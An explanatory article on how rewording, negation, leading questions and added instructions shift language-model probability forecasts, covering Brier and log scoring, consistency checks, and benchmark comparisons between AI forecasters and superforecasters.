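# How prompt framing shifts language model forecasts, and what elicitation design can fix

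## What is a language model forecast, and when does a change in wording count as a framing effect?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model forecast is the number it produces when asked for the probability of an event, such as a company going public by a certain date. Such forecasts now cover elections, interest rates, wars and company results, and several firms sell them. The forecasts depend partly on how the question is asked, a weakness that psychologists have long studied in people. A framing effect is the difference in probability between two prompts that ask the same question in different words. Recognising one takes some care, because forecasts also change for good reasons and sometimes by chance.

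### From question to probability

Metaculus, an online platform that runs forecasting tournaments for people and for automated forecasters ("bots"), has published the prompt its own bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt first gives the model the role of a professional forecaster at a job interview. It then provides the question, a paragraph of background, and the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for what counts as Yes. A news summary follows, because a model's training data stop at some earlier date, and then today's date. The instructions are to write down how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, and an instruction to give a probability between 0 and 100 on the final line.

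The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to these probabilities. An early draw affects everything after it, so the same prompt might produce a forecast of 12% on one run and 17% on the next, a variation called sampling noise. Metaculus' baseline bots combine five answers for each forecast they submit. The final percentage is also text, written as the last line of an argument, which is one reason any part of the prompt can affect it.

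Specialised systems add steps to this core. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves news, filters it for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and has a further model weigh their reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, after using 212 sources and taking five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

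### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its sign is reversed here, so lower is better on both scores.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
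|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 improves its Brier score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it does not. The change therefore improves the average score only if such events happen more than 80% of the time. On the log score the threshold is about 81%. The two scores differ more near certainty. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, where the worst possible is 1, and a log score of 4.6, where there is no upper limit.

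Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. A change in wording can therefore move a forecast without making it worse. Suppose it raises a forecast from 0.6 to 0.7. The expected score improves by 0.01 if the true chance is 0.7, but worsens by 0.03 if the true chance is 0.5. Since nobody observes q for a single event, we need scores over many resolved questions to tell whether a new wording tends to improve or worsen forecasts.

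A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance happen. A calibrated forecaster can still be inaccurate. If half of a set of questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who splits the same questions into two equal groups, gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, and is calibrated on both gets 0.09. A wording that raised every answer by five percentage points would harm calibration without changing how well the forecaster separates the two groups.

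### One question, three rewrites

In forecasting, a framing effect is a change in the forecast caused by a change in presentation that leaves the question and the evidence the same. It violates the principle that equivalent questions should get the same answer, which decision theorists call invariance. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, describes the failure as inputs with the same meaning drawing different responses because of their wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests for this by keeping the scenario and the decision fixed and changing only the sentence that gives the odds. A 60% chance of a good outcome, for instance, can also be stated as a 40% chance of a bad one.

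A question in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament asked, in short, whether OpenAI would file an S-1 (the registration statement that precedes a stock market listing) with the US securities regulator, the SEC, before March 15, 2026. Here are three ways to alter that prompt.

| Change | Altered prompt | What the forecast ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "By the end of March 14, 2026, will the SEC have received an S-1 from OpenAI?" | Stay the same |
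| Later deadline | "Will OpenAI file an S-1 before June 15, 2026?" | Rise or stay the same, since any filing that meets the March deadline also meets the June one |
| New evidence | The original question, with a line in the news summary: two newspapers report that OpenAI has hired banks for a listing | Rise, by an amount that depends on how often such reports come before a filing |

Only the paraphrase can reveal a framing effect on its own. If the deadline is extended to June, the model can reasonably raise its forecast, but lowering it would be a logical error. The model should take the newspaper reports into account without treating them as conclusive.

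Sampling noise complicates all three comparisons. If single answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of six points, the difference between one answer to the original and one answer to the paraphrase has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a five-point gap could easily be noise. With fifty runs of each wording, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Always picking the most likely token hides the noise but leaves the framing effect in place, because the model can still give one number for the first wording and another for the second.

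Whether two wordings are equivalent is a matter of judgement, and the paraphrase in the table may change the question. American companies may give the SEC a confidential draft months before they file publicly, and "received" could seem to include that draft where "file" does not. If the resolution criteria in the prompt specify that only a public filing counts, both wordings mean the same thing, and a gap between the answers is a framing effect. If the criteria leave the point open, the model may have given sensible answers to two different questions, which is how the range of 5 to 10% arose in Alexander's example of the common cold. A workable test is to treat two prompts as equivalent when they offer the same evidence and no possible course of events would resolve one as Yes and the other as No.

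Wording may sometimes be evidence too. Someone who asks whether a company will "finally" file suggests that they expect it to, and a reader may reasonably take that into account. This mostly doesn't matter in an experiment, because the researcher writes both versions and the choice between them gives no information about the company. In ordinary use the wording may give some information, but the person asking rarely knows more than the news summary contains, so it should have little effect on the forecast.

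*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how models' probabilities changed after the prompt gained sentences that strengthened or weakened the case for a claim. In three model configurations, strengthening sentences raised the probability by 14 to 26 points on average, and weakening ones lowered it by 21 to 26. The models were responding to information, as they should, although 16 to 29% of the added sentences left the local models' answers unchanged. Presenting the evidence as stated or as merely reported made a much smaller difference, 2.0 points for one of the models, Qwen3 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6). This difference should not count as a framing effect, because hearsay is weaker evidence than a plain fact and a careful reader would discount it, perhaps by more than Qwen3 did.

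### How good the forecasts are in late 2026

The most direct comparison with people comes from FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On each yes-or-no question, the professionals' median forecast competes with the median of a team of top bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team finished 20.03 points per question behind. Under Metaculus' log-based scoring, that is roughly the gap between giving 0.57 and 0.70 to an event that happens. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 1.25 points on 99 shared questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every bot that summer, down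 from nine in spring.

The other main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It scores forecasts on questions generated from databases of prices, temperatures and similar data, and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It compares the results with those of superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with an unusually good record of prediction. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that an infallible forecaster would score 100 and someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61.

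In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The p-value for a test of equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024, that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that weakens with time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

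Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the outcome, thought those cautions understated the problem. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they usually discuss and revise in teams. It also objects that many "market" questions are really database questions, and that at least one earlier model did little more than copy the market prices in its prompt. The point about the old baseline is sound, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus' reports of a large human lead, but those are now out of date. In the 2026 FutureEval seasons, people and bots forecast the same live questions, which removes the frozen baseline, and their results are also nearly equal. These seasons do not answer the complaint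 about teamwork, because Metaculus computes the professional "team" forecast afterwards from individual forecasts. They also do not answer the complaint about subject matter, because FutureEval questions resolve within a few months.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) rates AI forecasters as equal to or better than top people on traditional questions, but reports that experts still place them behind superforecasters on conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, how likely is a crash?". Both people and AI have forecast AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year, and it did.

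### Why wording matters more once people act on the number

When models forecast badly, sensitivity to wording was one source of error among many. It matters more once they match the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench's scale, an ordinary person's 62.8 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.138 and a superforecaster's 68.9 to about 0.097, a gap of about 0.04. If wording pushes a forecast ten points away from the true chance, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.01, a quarter of that gap. A push of twenty points worsens it by 0.04, which can reduce a system that otherwise matches superforecasters to the level of an ordinary person.

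The people who write the questions have changed as well. Astral Codex Ten says that hiring human superforecasters means weeks of waiting, a large bill, and a long conversation about what the client means, for instance whether the total number of colds should halve or the number of people who catch one. The conversation is tedious, but it is where somebody notices that a question can be read two ways. Anyone can now skip it by getting a forecast from a language model for a few dollars. Harford makes the related point that much of the value of forecasting exercises in general lies in experts and decision makers thinking a problem through together.

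Language model forecasts are reaching people who act on them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets probabilities from three AI companies beside those of experts and of the Metaculus community. One of the three, Mantic, set out in 2025 to supply forecasts of disruptions to businesses and governments. Decisions often depend on a threshold. A foundation that funds projects with at least a one-in-ten chance of success would reject a proposal at 7% and accept it at 12%. If the five-point difference came from the phrasing, the phrasing determined whether the proposal was funded. An applicant could also exploit this deliberately by spending a few dollars to try a dozen wordings and submitting the one that gave the highest probability.

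## How far do paraphrases, negations and leading questions move the forecast?

Suppose a researcher asks a model the OpenAI question in four equivalent wordings and gets four different percentages. The researcher can run each wording several times to see how much of the difference exceeds sampling noise.

### Splitting the variance

In this invented example, the researcher runs each wording five times, and the answers to each wording have a standard deviation of 4 points.

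| Wording | Average of five runs |
|---|---|
| "Will OpenAI file an S-1 with the SEC before March 15, 2026?" | 20% |
| "By the end of March 14, 2026, will OpenAI have filed an S-1 with the SEC?" | 26% |
| "Before March 15, 2026, is OpenAI going to file an S-1 with the SEC?" | 31% |
| "Will there be an S-1 filing by OpenAI with the SEC before March 15, 2026?" | 23% |

The mean of the four averages is 25%, and they lie −5, +1, +6 and −2 points from it. The squares of these distances add up to 66, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of wordings) gives a variance of 22. That overstates the effect of wording, because averaging five noisy answers still leaves a noise variance of 4²/5, or 3.2. Subtracting 3.2 from 22 leaves 18.8, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In this example, then, changing the wording moves the forecast about as much as rerunning the same wording.

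Four wordings are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If wording effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 2 to about 17 points. Testing more wordings would narrow this interval, but rerunning the same four would hardly help.

A noise level of 4 points is realistic. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) describe AuditForecast, a system that computes a base probability from a quantitative model where possible, then multiplies the odds by a factor for each further piece of evidence. They ran the full procedure, including web searches, five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the final probability averaged 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 10 points on 94 to 96% of questions. Forecasts might vary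 more when a model reasons in free prose.

All five runs used the same question, so these figures measure noise, not the effect of rewording the question. They include some accidental paraphrasing, though, because the model often described the same evidence differently from run to run. Cao and colleagues had another model group the descriptions that meant the same thing. Within a group, GPT-5.4 was consistent on whether the evidence favoured Yes or No in 86% of cases. The factors it assigned differed little in size, and their typical spread would move a 25% forecast to about 26.4%.

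Reports of very stable forecasts are hard to interpret until the variation is converted into points. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected 6,075 model forecasts three times each and found that about 96% of the variance was between survey cases rather than repeated calls. That share is high mostly because the cases differ from one another. If forecasts for different cases had a standard deviation of 20 points, the remaining 4% would correspond to noise of about 4 points, the same as in AuditForecast.

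A cleaner test of wording effects comes from outside forecasting. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) used models to label data with several supposedly equivalent versions of one prompt. The F statistic, which compares the variation between wordings with what noise alone would produce, was 32.3, compared with 6.9 in the invented example. A value near 1 would mean no wording effect. Restructuring the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 points against the other phrasings, and turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5. Swapping in synonyms made a difference of 3.2 points, which could be chance. These sizes may not carry over to forecasting, but their order suggests that reorganising a sentence is riskier than changing a word.

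### A price for inconsistency

A paraphrase should get the same probability as the original, and the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten such rules into a test that works before the outcomes are known. Real forecasts never obey the rules exactly, so the test measures how badly a set of forecasts breaks them.

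Their inconsistency score treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices at which it has to trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from the forecast f to p receives log(p/f) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. If the forecasts contradict each other, the trader can pick new prices that make money whatever happens. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

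For negation the calculation is short. Call the forecast for the event a and the forecast for its negation b, and let the trader move the two prices to p and 1 − p. If the event happens, the trader earns log(p² / (a(1 − b))). If it doesn't, the trader earns log((1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)). The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, and it is largest when p makes them equal. Solving for that p gives

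V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

If a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01, or one cent. The trader's price for the event is 0.447/0.995, or 0.45, which is halfway between the forecaster's direct answer of 0.5 and the 0.4 implied by its answer for the negation.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V reaches 0.01. The paraphrase rule uses the same formula with 1 − b in place of b. Two paraphrases count as a violation if their forecasts differ by about ten points near 50%, or by six points near 10% (7% against 13%). The measure is designed to be stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.90, which misses 1 by the same 0.10 as the first pair, but their V is 0.057, more than five times as large.

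### What the checks found in late 2024

The researchers took questions from Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and had GPT-4o write the logically related versions. They used another model call to remove versions that didn't have the intended logical relation. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The table shows the violation rates of o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, and the correlation across forecasters between average violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. F is the forecast, and each cell gives the result for platform questions first, then news questions.

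| Rule | What the forecasts should satisfy | o1-mini violations | Correlation with Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
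| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

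More than half of o1-mini's paraphrase pairs failed. Sampling noise explains some of these failures, but for forecasts near 50%, noise alone would produce that many only if single answers had a standard deviation of about 12 points, three times what Cao and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4. o1-mini did no worse on negation than on paraphrase, so the word "not" doesn't seem to have caused it particular trouble. The "consequence" and "and" rules look easier partly because they allow a range of answers, while the paraphrase and negation equations allow only one.

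Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, with inconsistency across all ten rules correlating with the Brier score at 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. But error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link is that better models do better at everything. The sample of forecasters was also small. The conditional rules tracked accuracy best, perhaps because it is hard to get three related probabilities to multiply correctly without some idea of how the events are related. Paraphrase and negation tracked it poorly on news questions. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes both checks, which may also help to explain why making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate.

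### Are newer models more consistent?

Later tests have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the report on the Prophet Arena forecasting benchmark, calls both robustness to prompt changes and logical consistency "largely mature" in most models. It tested robustness by checking whether calibration stays stable when the prompt varies, which can happen even if individual forecasts move.

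*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that individual answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, still broke the negation rule. The violation was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probability and 0.293 when the experimenters took the probability from its first answer token. For Jev, a model designed to return probabilities for set types of answer, it was 0.064. The gap remained after controls for noise between repeated runs. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a review of this literature, cites findings that models' forecasts also break the martingale property, under which a forecaster should not expect its own forecast to drift up or down.

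Recent commercial models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took factual, logical and visual questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". Models repeated their old answers in 37 to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna doing so about half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40% of the time. Repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. The study did not test forecasts, but if the same error occurred in forecasting, it would do the most damage to confident forecasts. A model that overlooked the "not" and gave 0.9 to both an event and its negation would have a V of 1.02. Seven such errors in a hundred pairs would be enough to produce o1-mini's average of 0.07 on the negation rule.

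The wording of a negation matters a great deal. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions containing words like "probably" and "might" followed from a premise. Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% on questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and 33.6% on questions that used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Yes to 23.5% of the "incorrect" or "invalid" questions and 84.5% of the "not" questions. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, so the models may have been responding to a real ambiguity. A forecaster is therefore better off asking whether the March 15 deadline will pass without a filing than asking "Will OpenAI not file by March 15?"

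Models are also sensitive to wording on legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models about 138 scenarios, using nine wordings of the question of whether a term covered the case. The model's verdict changed with the wording in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Four wordings, including those that asked about agreement with a negated statement, produced 67% of the minority verdicts. Without those four, the verdicts were still unanimous only a third of the time.

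### Individual forecasts change and the average score stays put

The most direct recent test of how rewording affects forecasts comes from finance. In November 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (*FinForesight*) tested GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each inside two programs that search for evidence. The models predicted whether a price would rise or fall around an event such as an earnings report, and what figures companies would publish, such as next quarter's revenue. The researchers then rephrased each question without changing its meaning or the evidence.

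Across the four combinations of model and program, between 17% and 24% of the predictions changed materially, meaning that the predicted direction flipped for price questions or the number moved beyond a set tolerance for company figures. The models' average scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, moved by less than 0.003. Among GPT-4.1-mini's forecasts of Hong Kong company figures, 35% changed and the score fell by 0.002.

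The change rate compares a reworded prompt with a single original answer, so it includes sampling noise. In a second part of the experiment, Liu and colleagues made trivial changes to the numbers in the prompt, such as adding a decimal place or changing the unit, and 7 to 9% of the predictions changed. That figure also includes sampling noise, so noise alone probably accounts for roughly that much at most. This leaves at least 10 to 15 percentage points of the change rate for the rewording, if the two comparisons used similar tolerances.

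Many predictions can change direction while the average score hardly moves. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether a share price will rise, and rewording moves 20 of its forecasts from 0.55 to 0.45. The Brier score for each of those 20 goes from 0.2025 to 0.3025 if the price rises, and from 0.3025 to 0.2025 if it doesn't. Forecasts this close to even are the easiest to flip, and about half of such events happen, so about ten scores get worse by 0.10, about ten improve by 0.10, and the average barely changes. The reported score change is also a signed average, so gains and losses offset each other, and it combines the rewordings with the harmless numerical changes, which shrinks it further.

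A stable average score shows that the reworded questions did as well as the originals. Sensitivity to wording can still reduce accuracy, because the original prompt is also just one wording among many and shifts the forecast in its own accidental way. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, as in the invented example, they worsen the expected Brier score of every wording by about 0.0019, and comparing two wordings cannot reveal the loss. That loss is small beside the gap of 0.04 between ordinary people and superforecasters.

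Other studies report only the average effect, which is small. In *KairosAgent* (2026), a language model describes the shape of a data series before a second model extrapolates it. Paraphrasing the descriptions changed the squared error by at most 0.002. This is good evidence that the paraphrases did no harm on average, but it does not show how many individual forecasts moved. Liu and colleagues used older models so that they could test them all on the same resolved questions, and newer models may be steadier. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its predictions less often than GPT-4.1-mini in both programs.

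### Leading questions and the lean towards Yes

These rewrites all try to stay neutral, whereas a leading question suggests an answer, either by naming it or by pointing to evidence for it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests these two routes separately, using 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a chain whose local shop has closed, and the model has to pick the type of legal issue. The correct answer is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". A neutral prompt lists the options, while a leading one might ask whether this is a consumer question. Other leading prompts begin with a selected fact from the case, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop, or combine the two approaches.

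Nine open models scored 55 to 62% on the neutral multiple-choice questions. They scored 70 to 90% when the question favoured the right answer and 48 to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Naming the wrong option lowered accuracy more than selecting facts that pointed to it. Mistral 7B, the most suggestible model on this measure, scored 27.5% when the question named a wrong answer and 85.2% when a neutral question came with misleading emphasis. Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.0% and 67.4%, and the larger models in each family were generally less affected. Every model always chose its most likely token, so sampling noise did not contribute to these differences.

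The study's most striking result is that no model got every version of any case right on yes-or-no questions. That result needs careful interpretation, because each case had more than fifty versions, and a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would still get at least one wrong in about two cases out of five. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The percentages can't be converted into points of probability, because the answer to each question was in the case, whereas a forecaster can't look up the answer.

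They do raise a suspicion that ordinary forecasting questions lead the model too, because every yes-or-no question names one of its two outcomes. "Will OpenAI file?" may push the model towards filing, just as "Is this a consumer question?" pushes it towards the consumer category. If this adds a constant t to every Yes forecast, a model whose underlying probability is p would give p + t to the event and 1 − p + t to its negation, which add up to 1 + 2t. Forecasts of 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its negation would then imply a lean of five points and an underlying probability of 0.45, the same as the trader's price.

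The violation rates in the table don't show whether such a lean exists. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 for an event and its negation get the same V as 0.5 and 0.6, although the first pair leans towards No and the second towards Yes. Comparing average forecasts with outcomes doesn't show it either, because the share of questions that resolve Yes depends on who wrote them. For example, questions written from a news article mostly resolve Yes, and Paleka and colleagues had to change the names and other details in theirs to correct for this. To measure the lean, a researcher needs forecasts for both versions of each question and has to keep the sign of the error.

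Studies outside forecasting suggest that some models lean towards Yes and others towards No. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this with tens of thousands of survey-style questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards No in English. Hasan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was Yes with its accuracy on those whose answer was No. DeepSeek-R1 32B did 73 points better on the Yes questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 did 25 points worse on them. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on both kinds of question, and seven of those leaned towards No. Jev leaned towards Yes, and *Beyond Calibration* traced most of its remaining negation error to a tendency to endorse whichever single statement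 it was given. Hasan and colleagues switched off written reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons before it gives a probability may lean less.

A lean towards Yes is also easy to confuse with optimism. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured live trading signals from three providers' models and found that all three leaned towards rising prices. That could come from the wording, if every prompt asked whether a price would rise, or from optimism about markets. Asking whether the price will fail to rise would separate the two explanations. A model that gives 60% to a rise and 40% to its negation is consistent across the two wordings, but it is still too bullish if prices rise only half the time.

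## Do instructions about method, role or setting make forecasts more accurate?

Forecasting prompts usually add instructions to the question. Metaculus' standard prompt, for example, includes a job interview scenario and a reminder about the status quo. Bot makers hope these instructions will improve forecasts. Unlike a paraphrase, an instruction is meant to change the answer, so it should be judged by whether the new answers are more accurate.

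### Thirty-seven instructions and a control

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the 37 added one idea to the control, such as reasoning step by step or looking up the base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past). The study tested all 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models saw no news, and the software always picked the most likely token to limit sampling noise.

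The researchers took each forecast's Brier score and subtracted the control's score on the same question from the same model, so negative numbers are improvements. Their main analysis was a regression that allows for differences between questions and between models. They also averaged the roughly 390 differences for each prompt.

| Instruction | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Brier change (regression) | Brier change (plain average) |
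|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | | |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in Yes | 15.2 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | 15.9 | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | 17.1 | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| A $100 tip for a perfect forecast, shrinking to nothing at 50% | 16.0 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
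| Start from a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule | 19.9 | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, select the best | 17.5 | +0.033 | +0.028 |

With 37 comparisons, one or two would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which raises p-values to limit the share of false discoveries. In the regression, only the last two prompts in the table still differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. In the plain averages, the gains from the two base-rate prompts remained significant after the correction, but that analysis wrongly treats four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence.

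The published p-values for the helpful prompts look too high. The largest gain, 0.014, is 2.56 standard errors from zero, which gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.010. Correcting for 37 tests raises it to 0.128. The paper lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one, so the researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. With a single correction, the gain is still not significant at the 5% level, but it is much closer. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect modest gains such as 0.01, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.0055.

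Prompts in real use combine several ideas, so the second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts merged the most promising instructions from the first study, some came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools, and the rest came from earlier forecasting papers. None reliably beat the control. The best one, which combined base rates, pros and cons, and imagined successes and failures, gained 0.009. The two base-rate instructions together gained 0.004, less than either had gained alone, and base rates combined with step-by-step reasoning gained nothing. The researchers had picked these instructions because they did well on the same questions, which should have made the combinations look better than they were. The gains shrank anyway, which suggests that some of the original gains were luck.

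One of the longer prompts, written by superforecasters for ForecastBench, clearly made forecasts worse (+0.023). It asks for two or three events that would change the odds, new odds given each event, and then a final judgement.

### Bolder forecasts

Every instruction in the table moved forecasts further from 50%, whether or not it improved accuracy. A forecast at distance d from 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 + d² − d if it is on the right side and 0.25 + d² + d if it is on the wrong side. Lower scores are better, so the d² term worsens the score in both cases, while the d term improves it when the forecast is on the right side and worsens it otherwise.

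The published means and standard deviations give the average cost for each prompt, and the change in the plain average then gives the change in net reward.

| Instruction | Change in cost of boldness | Change in net reward for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | +0.017 | +0.033 |
| Superforecaster role | +0.013 | +0.019 |
| Bayes' rule | +0.027 | +0.002 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.015 | −0.013 |

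Step-by-step reasoning made the models' forecasts bolder, mostly in the right direction. The superforecaster role had a smaller effect of the same kind, and the gain from bolder forecasts only slightly exceeded the penalty. The Bayesian prompt also made forecasts bolder, but with almost no gain, so the score worsened by nearly the full penalty. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying probabilistic reasoning. Asking the models to propose and select answers made forecasts bolder and more often wrong in direction.

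The base-rate prompts may have improved accuracy partly by lowering the average forecast, which fell from 45.3% under the control to about 43%. If most of the 100 questions resolved No, any instruction that slightly lowered all the forecasts would have helped. The same instruction would then help less on questions that mostly resolve Yes.

The order of the steps can also change a forecast with little or no effect on its accuracy. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared prompts that asked for the score of a football match first with prompts that asked for the probabilities first. The average Brier score differed by 0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029, which rules out all but a small effect. Asking for probabilities first raised the share of predicted draws by about four percentage points, even though it slightly lowered the average probability of a draw.

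### Playing an expert

The superforecaster line in the table is a persona, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) tested personas on a much larger scale, using the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. The researchers selected 2,368 descriptions of monetary policy experts from a public collection of about 370 million character descriptions and had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the survey as each expert. GPT-4o also answered each round 100 times with no persona. All the prompts contained the bank's latest press release and current economic figures.

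The personas did not measurably improve accuracy, and their forecasts varied far less than those of real economists. In a typical round, the standard deviation of forecasts for the next year's inflation was 0.04 percentage points across the personas and 0.24 across the human panel, and the middle half of the personas gave exactly the same number. The economic figures in the prompt apparently determined the forecast, regardless of the persona.

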